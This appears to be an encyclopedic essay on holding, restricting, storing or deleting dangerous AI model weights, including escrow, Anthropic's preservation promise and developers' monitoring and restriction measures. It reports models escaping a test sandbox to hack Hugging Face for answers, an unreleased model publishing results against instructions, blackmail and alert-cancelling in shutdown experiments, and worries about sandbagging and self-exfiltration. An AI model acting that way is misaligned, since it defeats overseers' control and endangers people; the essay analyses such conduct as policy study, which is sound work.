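# Custody and containment of dangerous AI models, including third-party escrow

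## What it means to take an AI model out of use

Custody and containment are ways for a developer, a government or an outside body to handle an AI model that is too dangerous for ordinary use without destroying it. Custody means holding the model's files and controlling who may copy, run or release them. Containment means using technical limits to restrict what the model can reach or change while it runs. In 2026 several large developers withheld models from the public over safety concerns, and questions that had mostly been discussed in policy papers became practical.

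Taking a model out of use can mean only that a company stops offering it as a service. Companies regularly retire old models this way, and TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists the dates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have set through the spring of 2027. After its date, a retired model stops answering requests, or, with some Google models, the requests go to a newer one. The retired model's files can stay on the company's disks. Anyone who has the files and suitable machines can start the model again, which matters far more if the model is dangerous than if it is only obsolete.

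### The file and its copies

Physically, an AI model is a large file of numbers. *Background*, a chapter in a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), calls these numbers weights and describes them as values the model learned during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training adjusts those strengths over a very large number of examples until the network produces useful output.

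A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Copying it costs almost nothing, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The file containing a model's weights does nothing without software that performs the calculations in the right order and specialized chips with enough memory to hold the weights. These requirements slow down someone who has improperly obtained a large model, though perhaps not for long, since cloud companies rent out suitable machines by the hour.

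Copies of a model build up from the first days of training. Training software saves the weights at intervals so that engineers can resume after a crash, and each of these checkpoints is a model that can run. Late checkpoints may be nearly as capable as the finished product. Storage systems add backups. A company with millions of users loads the same weights onto many groups of chips, often in several data centers and sometimes in another company's cloud. Test teams also have their own versions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes evaluations that use "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the public version, so some internal copies are more dangerous than the public one.

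People can also make derivatives, which are models made from another model. NTIA lists the usual methods: fine-tuning (further training on new data), quantization (storing the weights as less precise numbers), pruning (removing some weights) and merging several models into one. These typically take far less skill and computing power than training from scratch. Quantization to four bits per weight would shrink the two-terabyte file above to half a terabyte. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an old one's answers, requires access only to those answers, not to the old weights.

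An order to withdraw "the model" has to specify which of these files it covers, and someone has to find them. Exact copies are easy to identify because a cryptographic signature can show that a file matches the one its developer issued. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) summarizes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend this check because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is". But a fine-tuned or quantized version contains different numbers, so it no longer matches the original signature. To find these derivatives, an investigator depends on the developer's own records of who made them.

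### Why anyone would withdraw a model

Three hazards lead to withdrawal, and the most familiar is misuse by people. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, according to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, hackers had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to attack organizations in 14 countries.

Theft of the weights is a separate hazard, because a thief can run the model without the developer monitoring it. The public examples are imperfect. A Meta language model leaked online in 2023, according to a press report that NTIA cites. In May 2026 hackers took 450 repositories from the French developer Mistral AI. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) lists source code and training data among the stolen material, but not weights, and Mistral said its core systems were unaffected.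 Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is setting up new computing systems to better protect its weights from theft.

The remaining hazard is that the model itself may act without authorization. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied packages to the test environment, reached the internet, and then searched Hugging Face for the solutions to the test. The incident is good evidence that a sealed test environment can fail, but weaker evidence of how the versions that customers use would behave, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the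 tested models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks.

Switching a model off removes only some of these hazards. A model that nobody runs cannot help a hacker or break out of a test, but its weights are still worth stealing, and a thief who runs them can bring back both of the other dangers. Closing a model to the public while staff go on using it achieves less. Transformer points out that the public had no access to the versions that attacked Hugging Face.

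### Holding, running and deciding

Much of the confusion about withdrawing an AI model comes from failing to distinguish the powers to hold its weights, to run it, and to decide who else may do either.

Ordinary customers use a model without holding its weights. They send requests to the developer's servers through a web page or a programming interface (an API) and get answers back. Intruders can gain the same kind of access. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* recounts how outsiders used knowledge from a data breach to get into a restricted Anthropic model. Such access is a serious failure of control, but it is less serious than losing the weights, because the developer can still cut the intruders off.

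Someone can also hold a model's weights without being free to run them, as a draft standard from the company OPAQUE shows. The standard, called the Weight Custody Manifest, is for AI builders whose customers want a model on their own machines. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the customer stores the weights in encrypted form. A key broker (a service that guards the decryption key) releases the key only after the customer's chips produce a cryptographic report, known as an attestation, showing that the hardware and software meet the builder's conditions. The standard is still a developer preview, and OPAQUE's stated aim is to protect intellectual property, not to contain dangerous models.

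Someone who has neither a model's file nor the chips that run it can still decide whether it stays in use. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong* mentions that the Trump administration restricted access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, in June 2026. Cloud companies also make some of these decisions. According to TecAdmin, Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for the Claude models they offer.

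A company that announces it has withdrawn a model has usually only stopped outsiders from running it. The company still has the weights and decides what happens to them. If its own staff also stop using the model, the model is suspended. If the company also moves the weights to storage with no network connection, the model is in cold storage.

### The options

The table below sorts the arrangements by who holds the weights and what use the rules permit. Each combination is a tier. Deletion is not in the table because it leaves no weights to hold or use. A dash marks a combination without a clear example.

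| Permitted use | Developer holds | State holds | Third party holds | Control divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Claude Sonnet 5.5, a hosted commercial model | – | Claude models on Amazon's and Google's clouds | – |
| Restricted | Mythos Preview, for selected organizations | Government control of models like Mythos (debated) | – | Weight Custody Manifest (developer preview) |
| Research only | OpenAI's pre-release model in internal hacking tests | – | Weights for vetted researchers only (proposed) | – |
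| None | Unreleased OpenAI model, pulled back in 2026 | – | Escrow deposit (proposed) | Encrypted weights with a split key (proposed) |

The developer's column is the only one with a real case in every row. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview out of general release and offers it to selected organizations for defensive security work. Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public in September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The entry under "none" is less certain. Transformer describes an unreleased OpenAI model that the company pulled back after it got onto the internet against instructions and posted its test results publicly, but this may have been a pause rather than a lasting end to all use.

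A developer can also cancel a model's release. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI dropped its plan to release the model in October 2026 because it had become worse at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking their permission. That decision rules out general use but does not by itself prevent the company's researchers from running the model.

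The state's column has only one entry, which comes from a debate. The June directive doesn't count because it concerns access and leaves the weights with the developer. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball asks whether models as capable as Mythos should reach the public at all or stay under government control, then argues against nationalizing the companies that build them.

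Third parties already hold working copies of commercial models that run in cloud companies' data centers, but they hold them to sell access, not to guard withdrawn models. NTIA gives its proposal for vetted researchers as an example of structured access, which grants different people different levels of access at different times. Escrow would go further by having the developer deposit the weights with an outside body, the escrow agent, which could return them or pass them on only under conditions the parties had written down in advance.

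Divided control means that no party can run the model alone. The Weight Custody Manifest achieves part of this by having different parties hold the encrypted file and its key. A stricter design would use secret sharing, in which several holders each have a piece of the key and a set number of them must combine their pieces before anyone can decrypt the weights.

### Why publication is final

Every cell in the table applies only while someone knows where the copies are, which is no longer possible once the weights are published. NTIA notes that after a developer posts a model's weights for anyone to download, making it an "open-weight" model, the developer can no longer rescind access or see what users do. A hosting site can take the files down, but people who already have them can pass them on by other routes. Mistral AI released one model, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol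 designed so that no single party controls it. A leak has the same effect as a deliberate release.

A developer's safeguards are also easy to remove once a model's weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button" and that users can fine-tune away the built-in protections at minimal cost. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety tests. After the release, hundreds of "abliterated" versions appeared with the model's refusals removed, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found that Hugging Face now lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated". If OpenAI later decided that gpt-oss was dangerous, it could take only its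 own copy into custody.

Legal remedies solve only part of the problem. License terms can forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the license. Takedown requests are somewhat more likely to work for very large or heavily used models because, as NTIA observes, these are more likely to run in commercial data centers, where there is an identifiable company to approach. Some users see the permanence of open models as an advantage. TecAdmin recommends them to readers tired of forced migrations because "an open model on your own server never gets retired".

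So the choice has to come before publication. Staged release keeps the choice open for longer, because the developer widens access step by step and watches for harm before each new step. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* discusses it as something a government might mandate. Some companies that built their reputations on open weights have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba issued the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without weights, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a new framework under which DeepSeek may restrict the release of weights.

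Withholding weights can also hinder defenders. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in at the company, guardrails on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a July letter that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers. That is a serious argument for publishing many models, but publication remains just as hard to reverse, and custody is possible only while every copy of a model is held by a known party.

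Proposals for such a model include deleting it, leaving it with its developer under restrictions, placing it under government control, depositing it with an escrow agent or an international body, and dividing control so that nobody can run it alone. Supporters of these options disagree about whether anyone can keep a withdrawn model secure for as long as it stays dangerous, and about who should decide when a model moves from one tier to another. They also disagree about whether custody is pointless if there are stray copies or separately built models with much the same dangerous capability.

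## Deleting a dangerous model or keeping it

Deletion removes more risk than any other option, at least for the copies that a model's holder can find. Nobody can steal deleted weights, and no later manager can decide to run them again. Deletion is also the only option the holder can't reverse. The debate over it intensified in November 2025, when Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its released models for as long as the company exists. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied that this would be reckless for some models.

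### Häggström's scenario

Häggström's argument in *On model weight preservation* starts from his low confidence in evaluations, the tests developers run before release to check a model for dangerous capabilities. He doubts them partly because a capable model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. People have also kept discovering new abilities in models for months after release, at least since GPT-4 in 2023.

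Suppose Anthropic has already released a model when someone discovers that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons, hacking or improving AI systems. The company must first be able to switch the model off everywhere, and fast. Häggström pictures a data center with gasoline in its sprinklers. The company must then decide whether to keep the weights. If it does, an outsider may steal them, or the model itself or a related model may copy them out of the company's systems (self-exfiltration). Häggström argues that if the danger is severe enough, this risk is unacceptable and Anthropic should break its promise to keep the weights. He also thinks the scenario is plausible enough that Anthropic should not have made the promise at all.

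Theft by people, including employees, is the strongest part of Häggström's case against cold storage. The danger of self-exfiltration is greatest before the shutdown, when nobody yet suspects anything, because a stored file can't copy itself. Deleting the company's copies afterwards would do nothing about a copy that had already got out. A related model that is still running is a more lasting problem, since it could try to copy the stored file, and the break-in at Hugging Face makes this less far-fetched. But such a model couldn't directly reach a disk with no network connection.

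His conclusion therefore depends on how well a company can guard an offline disk. In a discussion of the essay, he accepted that offline storage might sometimes make sense because researchers could study the model. He objected to a prior promise distorting that decision.

### The deletion clause in Anthropic's safety policy

When Anthropic made its promise, it already had a rule for deleting models it could not protect. The rule was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk.

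In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) distinguished the risks of using a model from those that "arise from merely possessing" one. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stronger protections at each level. If staff found during training that a model had reached a level the company was not ready for, they would immediately lock down access to the weights. A group including the chief executive and the head of information security would then decide whether the model was dangerous enough to delete.

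A model that already had customers, as in Häggström's scenario, fell under a milder rule. Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers. The company expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model, because it intended its tests to give early warning. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better methods) and leave a sixfold margin below the dangerous level.

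The sixfold margin depended on the quality of the tests. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) lists evaluations that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and one domain in which the tests were not designed to establish the margin. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but Häggström's scenario depends on lapses of this kind.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) made deletion an obligation in some cases. The obligation applied to models that needed ASL-3 protection, for instance because they could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. If Anthropic couldn't provide the required security immediately, it would first try an interim measure, such as moving the weights to an isolated, single-purpose network. If no interim measure reduced the risk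 enough, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights", though it said this should rarely be necessary. If the problem was how people used the model, Anthropic would instead replace it with a less capable one and might bring it back later.

So the clause would have required Anthropic to delete a dangerous model only if the company could not secure it. ASL-3 security was meant to stop criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not a state program that specifically targeted Anthropic. The company could therefore have kept a model that was safe from criminals but vulnerable to a determined intelligence service. There was also no threshold for hacking ability, which Anthropic only undertook to keep assessing, so hacking, one of Häggström's three examples, would not have triggered deletion on its own.

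Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, kept the clause committing the company to delete a model it could not secure. That November, Anthropic also promised to keep every model it had released. The two commitments could conflict, and Anthropic did not say in its announcement which would take priority.

The conflict ended in February 2026, because version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no deletion clause. Anthropic now recommends that developers of dangerous models make a strong argument that theft of the weights won't significantly raise the chance of catastrophe, but it does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It says it rewrote the policy because, if one developer paused for safety while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. That is a reasonable argument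 about pausing, but a less convincing reason to keep a model that its developer can't protect, since a theft would do harm whatever competitors did, unless they had already released something just as dangerous.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, has no deletion clause either. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in cases beyond those the policy lists. The policy doesn't forbid deletion, but Anthropic has dropped its commitment to delete while keeping the one to preserve.

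### Deletion as a legal remedy

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy models or algorithms over privacy rather than danger. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, covered both the data and the algorithms derived from it. In 2021 the FTC required the photo storage company Everalbum to destroy facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the FTC ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete the images from its facial recognition system and any algorithms developed from them.

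Checking that the models had been deleted relied heavily on the companies themselves. Everalbum, for example, had 90 days to destroy its models and then had to confirm in a sworn statement that it had done so. An executive who lies in such a statement risks prosecution, but an honest one can sign it without knowing about a backup that an engineer made two years earlier.

That may be good enough for the FTC, which aims to deprive a company of what it gained from data it should not have used. A forgotten copy that nobody runs brings the company no gain. But one forgotten copy of a model that can help design a weapon could defeat the purpose of deleting it, so an order to destroy a dangerous model would need stricter checks than those in these cases.

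Developers can also remove the effects of bad data without destroying the whole model. *AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) surveys the methods for removing these effects. The simplest is to discard the weights and retrain on the remaining data, which is certain to work but expensive for a large model. Selective forgetting, often called machine unlearning, is cheaper. Engineers estimate how the unwanted data changed the weights and adjust them to undo the change. This estimate is unreliable for large networks, so engineers may add random noise to cover what they missed. The noise makes the model less accurate, and the guarantee of removal is still only probabilistic. Developers can also plan ahead by training separate submodels on separate parts of the data, so that they can later drop a submodel if its data turns out to be bad.

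Achille and colleagues discuss removing the influence of particular training data. That may not be enough to remove a dangerous skill, because a model may be able to help with a weapon using what it learned from thousands of harmless textbooks. They also warn that forcing a model to do badly on chosen material is not the same as making it forget, and can expose that material to attack. A developer who needs to be certain a dangerous capability is gone would have to discard the whole model.

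### How deletion works

Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the disk's index, and the data stays in place until the computer reuses the space. Overwriting that space with zeros or random numbers works well on magnetic hard drives but is less reliable on solid-state drives, which move data around to spread the wear on their memory cells. A solid-state drive may write the new numbers to fresh cells and leave the old data intact, so the operator has to use the drive's built-in erase command or shred the hardware.

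Destroying the encryption key is faster. If the developer has stored the weights only in encrypted form, they are unreadable without the key. A 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, too many for any computer to search. Destroying every copy of the key therefore makes every encrypted copy of the weights unreadable at once, including backups in distant data centers and copies that a thief took earlier.

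The method fails if anyone has kept the key or an unencrypted copy of the weights. Unencrypted copies are a real concern with AI models, because the weights normally have to be decrypted in a machine's memory to run the model. Over months of service, many machines hold readable weights, and an engineer with enough access could save them to another disk.

To delete a model carefully, staff would therefore first stop every running copy. They would then list everywhere the weights have been, destroy the encryption keys, and wipe or shred any drive that ever held a readable copy. Making the list is probably the hardest part, because developers accumulate so many checkpoints, backups and test versions. Häggström's gasoline would destroy the machines in one building but not backups kept elsewhere. Even a thorough developer would struggle to prove to outsiders that no copy remains.

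### Reasons to keep the weights

Storage itself is cheap. Advocates of preservation estimate that keeping a multi-terabyte model on ordinary cloud infrastructure costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with spare copies. That is less than 0.01% of the development cost of a model that took hundreds of millions of dollars to build.

The figure leaves out high security, so it is misleading for a dangerous model. Anthropic expected in 2024 that meeting its ASL-3 security standard would take roughly 5–10% of its employees. A vault for a few disconnected disks would need far fewer people, because that standard covers a whole company with models in daily use. Still, thirty years of guards, inspections and controlled access would cost much more than the disks.

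The most practical reason to pay to keep a withdrawn model is that the withdrawal may have been a mistake. Anthropic's first policy allowed for false alarms by having staff check whether a triggered test had been too cautious. If the developer has already deleted the model when it discovers such an error, paying to train it again may not reproduce it. Achille and colleagues note that small changes in the training process can produce a model that behaves noticeably differently, even with the same design and data.

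Advocates of keeping the weights sometimes argue that a company should store a model first and decide later whether to delete it, because deletion is irreversible. This is a good reason to wait a few days while staff secure the weights, but a weaker reason to wait years, because theft is just as irreversible and becomes more likely the longer the file exists.

Researchers also need the model to find out what went wrong. Logs record what it did, but researchers can only run it again under different conditions, and see whether it behaves the same way, if they have the weights. A reader of Häggström's essay proposed keeping a dangerous model in an offline, maximum-security facility where safety researchers could dissect it for a limited period before permanently deleting it. The value of studying the model depends on what made it dangerous. If it was simply very good at biology, researchers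 may learn too little to justify the risk. If it had concealed its abilities from its testers, the weights could be the best evidence of how it did so, and developers would want to know that before training the next model the same way.

After an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, a court or regulator might also want the models kept so that independent experts can test the company's account of how they behaved. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit generally has a duty to preserve relevant evidence, and deleting the weights could breach that duty. Deletion could also look like an attempt to hide something, even if the developer had good safety reasons for it.

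OpenAI retired GPT-4o when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, and the company soon restored the older model, which it could do only because it still had the weights. Users' attachment is a reason to keep a harmless model, but it counts for very little when the model could help someone build a weapon.

Some people would also keep the weights for the model's own sake. If an AI model can have experiences or preferences that matter morally, deleting it might wrong it, while storing it lets someone run it again later. Häggström considers it uncertain that models can have such experiences or preferences, but thinks the possibility is serious enough to justify some precaution. For a dangerous model, this argument supports cold storage over deletion and doesn't require anyone to run the model.

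The last reason to keep a model is that people might someday want to make agreements with AI systems. A developer might, for example, promise to preserve a model in return for the model disclosing its real goals. Such a promise would have little credibility if developers had a record of breaking their promises. It is currently hard for outsiders to check whether a company has kept an old model, though supporters of preservation have proposed cryptographic proofs of retention.

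### What Anthropic promised

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", for at least as long as the company exists. It gives four reasons: some models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and, most speculatively, the models' own welfare may be at stake.

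The promise does not cover an experimental model that staff tested briefly and never put to significant use, and Anthropic does not define "significant". The announcement does not mention checkpoints or variants with weaker guardrails. The promise would lapse if the company went bankrupt. It also doesn't oblige Anthropic to run a preserved model or give anyone access to it, so the company could keep the promise by storing a dangerous model on an encrypted disk in a vault.

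Anthropic will also interview each model it retires about the model's development and use, and record any preferences without committing to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement and asked the company to standardize the interviews and give more support to users who would miss a retired model. Claude Opus 3, which the company retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In August 2026, Anthropic's customer page *Model deprecations* still included the preservation promise, along with the company's hope of making past models publicly available again at some point.

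In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, from November 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's promise went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. A company may keep old weights without promising to, as OpenAI's return to GPT-4o shows, but it remains free to delete them whenever it likes.

### Evidence that models resist replacement

The safety argument for the promise is that a model facing deletion might do something harmful to avoid it. Much of the evidence comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study that tested 16 models from several developers.

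In the main experiment, the researchers gave each model a harmless business goal and access to the email of a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, almost all the blackmail disappeared. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room and the model could cancel the alert that would have saved him. Most of the models canceled it in at least some runs.

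These rates are a poor guide to how often a model would do this in ordinary use, because the researchers built the situation to leave the model almost no harmless way to avoid replacement. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. This difference makes it harder to dismiss the result as a model playing along with an obvious exercise, though a model's statement about what it believes is weak evidence of what drives its behavior.

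Anthropic reports that in other tests, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival and turned to harmful methods only when it had no other options. It objected most to replacement by a model that did not share its values. If that is right, storing the old weights would solve only part of the problem, because the successor would still take over the work. None of these results shows that a promise of preservation would have reduced the blackmail.

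The more recent case in which models broke into Hugging Face is little evidence of how a model would respond to its own retirement, because those models were trying to get the answers to a test.

### Whether a promise should placate a model

Häggström accepts the experiments but rejects the inference drawn from them. He thinks a society that arranges its affairs to avoid angering its AI models has already gone too far. If people adopt a policy because the opposite policy might provoke a model into dangerous behavior, he argues, they should never have developed and deployed that model.

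The best reply is that this argument concerns an earlier decision. Companies had already deployed several of the models that resorted to blackmail in the tests, and someone still had to decide how to retire them. If an easily kept promise makes retirement any safer, refusing to make it would not undo the original mistake. Anthropic also doesn't rely on the promise alone. It describes training models to respond better to retirement as part of the solution, and changing the circumstances of retirement as an additional measure.

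For a harmless old model, storage is cheap enough that this reply seems sufficient.

The promise becomes a problem when a model is dangerous. It rules out deletion, which may be the safest response, in order to avoid provoking the model that people have most reason to delete. Häggström's worry about where such concessions lead also has some basis, because Anthropic is exploring ways to give past models "some concrete means of pursuing their interests".

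### Whether the promise can have an exception

One compromise is to preserve every model except those that prove dangerous. This would change almost nothing for users and researchers, because most retired models would still be covered. But the promise of preservation would lose much of its value as a safety measure, because the models most able to do harm would be unprotected. If models do act to avoid deletion, a capable one would also have a reason to hide its abilities, since their discovery would lead to its deletion. Häggström distrusts evaluations because of this kind of sandbagging.

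A narrower exception would do less damage. The developer could promise to put a dangerous model into cold storage and to delete the weights only if it can't protect them. Anthropic's 2024 policy worked roughly this way, with an isolated network first and deletion as the last resort. Under such a rule, a model would gain less by hiding its abilities, because their discovery would normally lead to storage, not deletion. It would still have some incentive to hide them, since a model that nobody considers dangerous would face no risk of deletion.

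The exception would also have to be specific. If the developer could invoke it whenever storage became inconvenient, people and models would have little reason to trust the promise. The developer would need to state in advance the level of security it requires, which attackers that security must withstand, and who decides whether it has failed. The 2024 clause covered part of this, but it left out the state attackers most likely to want a dangerous model.

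With those conditions, a preservation promise could keep most of its value and still allow for Häggström's scenario. Anthropic's November 2025 announcement contains no such exception. If the company could not secure a dangerous model it had released, it would have to break the promise or keep weights that someone might steal.

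## Leaving the model with its developer under restrictions

The simplest alternative to deleting a dangerous model is to leave it with the company that built it and limit what anyone can do with it. The developer already has the chips to run the model, staff who know how it behaves, and records of how people have used it. Leaving the weights in place also avoids giving a copy to a government or other outside body. The developer can adjust the restrictions in small steps, for example by turning off one function for one group of customers and turning it back on the next day.

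Monitoring is a large part of this advantage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system the company built after the break-in at Hugging Face. Detectors read a model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

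An outside custodian would have to build something similar to run the model safely, but not to keep the weights on an offline disk. The developer's expertise therefore matters much more when a model stays in use than when it goes into cold storage.

### A toolkit for restricting a model

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) contains the most systematic list of restrictions. The list is meant for cases where a model turns out to be dangerous after release, either because earlier tests missed something or because a later change made the model more powerful. In one scenario, a company lets customers send many more requests per hour. This makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and someone uses them to destabilize a small country's government. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved, such as emergency services.

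The table below groups their restrictions by what the developer limits. The last column combines their advice on preparation with what each restriction would need in practice.

| What the developer limits | Examples | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block particular people, or serve only an approved list | Verified identities, including those of people who reach the model through another company's app |
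| Frequency | Cap the number of requests, users or applications | Usage records that show what normal demand looks like |
| Functions | Filter answers, disable fine-tuning, or restrict the model's ability to act on its own | Tested filters and reduced versions of the model |
| Purposes | Forbid high-stakes uses, offer a narrower model, or cut off tools such as web browsing | Terms of use and checks on what customers do |
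| All access | Withdraw the model, cut its power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Substitutes for critical customers, contracts that allow withdrawal, and cooperation from cloud companies |

A developer can combine these restrictions, for example by letting outside auditors fine-tune the full model while ordinary users get a version they can't modify. A list of approved users is particularly useful in an emergency, because the developer can cut off everybody else while the customers who depend on the model most keep their access. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers limited protection because, as O'Brien and his coauthors point out, the usual method steers the model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them.

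The developer has to do most of the work before any incident, by deciding which events will trigger a restriction, who can impose it, and which restrictions should take effect automatically. Automatic triggers suit failures that unfold too fast for people to discuss, but staff also need the power to step in when the monitoring has missed something. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving the whole process to one owner, probably the company's security operations center, so that nobody has to work out who is in charge during the emergency.

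Full withdrawal becomes harder the longer a model has been in use. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days because it generated made-up information. Hardly anyone depended on either yet. Withdrawing a model that businesses have built into their products for a year could break those products and drive the businesses to a competitor, so the developer has a strong reason to choose a milder measure.

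Sometimes milder measures won't work. In another of the paper's scenarios, hackers use a leaked model to write prompts that get past a different company's filters. That company considers limiting its own model to approved customers, but decides that the hackers could break into their accounts, so it shuts off access for everyone. It restores access after retraining its filters against the leaked model and testing them, perhaps with outside experts certifying the result.

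These restrictions are all designed for models that people reach through an interface the developer controls. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that most of them can't be enforced once the weights are public.

### Anthropic's Mythos models

From the start, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to an approved list of organizations, which got access in April 2026 through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic kept the weights, and participants use the model for tasks such as finding software flaws before attackers can exploit them.

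Limiting access to a list of approved users works well for hacking ability, because attackers and defenders need much the same skill and the main difference is who is using it. But anyone who gets into an approved user's account gets past the list. Outsiders got into Mythos with knowledge from a data breach, exploiting roughly the same weakness that led the company in O'Brien's scenario to shut its model off completely.

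In June Anthropic widened access by releasing one model as two products. Fable 5 came with safeguards for general use, and Mythos 5 went to vetted users. Anthropic could sell the model to the public without making it less capable, once it had built safeguards it considered good enough. The US government restricted access to Mythos and Fable 5 the same month, so the company was not the only one deciding who could use them.

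Anthropic offers Fable 5 as a general product but means to reserve some abilities for vetted users, an arrangement that depends heavily on safeguards. A user who gets around them may reach the reserved abilities, and a thief who takes the weights avoids any filter that runs separately on Anthropic's servers. Fable 5's weights therefore need the same protection as those of Mythos 5.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

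Restrictions can also apply to a company's own staff. OpenAI had an unreleased model, built to work on long tasks, that attracted attention in May 2026 for its mathematics. No one outside the company had access to it. The model got onto the internet against instructions and published its own test results. OpenAI logged its misbehavior, withdrew it from internal use and kept the weights while researchers worked out how to control it better.

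OpenAI restored the model after improving its safeguards, including its monitoring. Transformer quotes Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at the company, announcing that the model was in use again, at least internally. Another employee thought it a good sign that OpenAI had taken down a well-loved system even though doing so slowed its own research.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the model is some of the best evidence that a developer can be a responsible custodian, since no law required it. But OpenAI also decided on its own that the new safeguards were good enough. The toolkit includes a ban on a model's return until an independent review approves it, which would have given that decision to someone else. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened, so outsiders couldn't question the decision before then.

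### OpenAI's Astra models

The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra started before its release. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, bars the company from deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. The policy also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks might be Critical.

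The company then required its strictest security for all work involving Astra. In mid-August OpenAI reported that some training and tests met the new requirements but a significant number of other tasks remained paused. Each task could resume once staff moved it to an environment that met the stricter standard, and safety research went first. Of the 2026 cases, this one had the clearest condition for resuming work, because engineers could check whether an environment met the standard.

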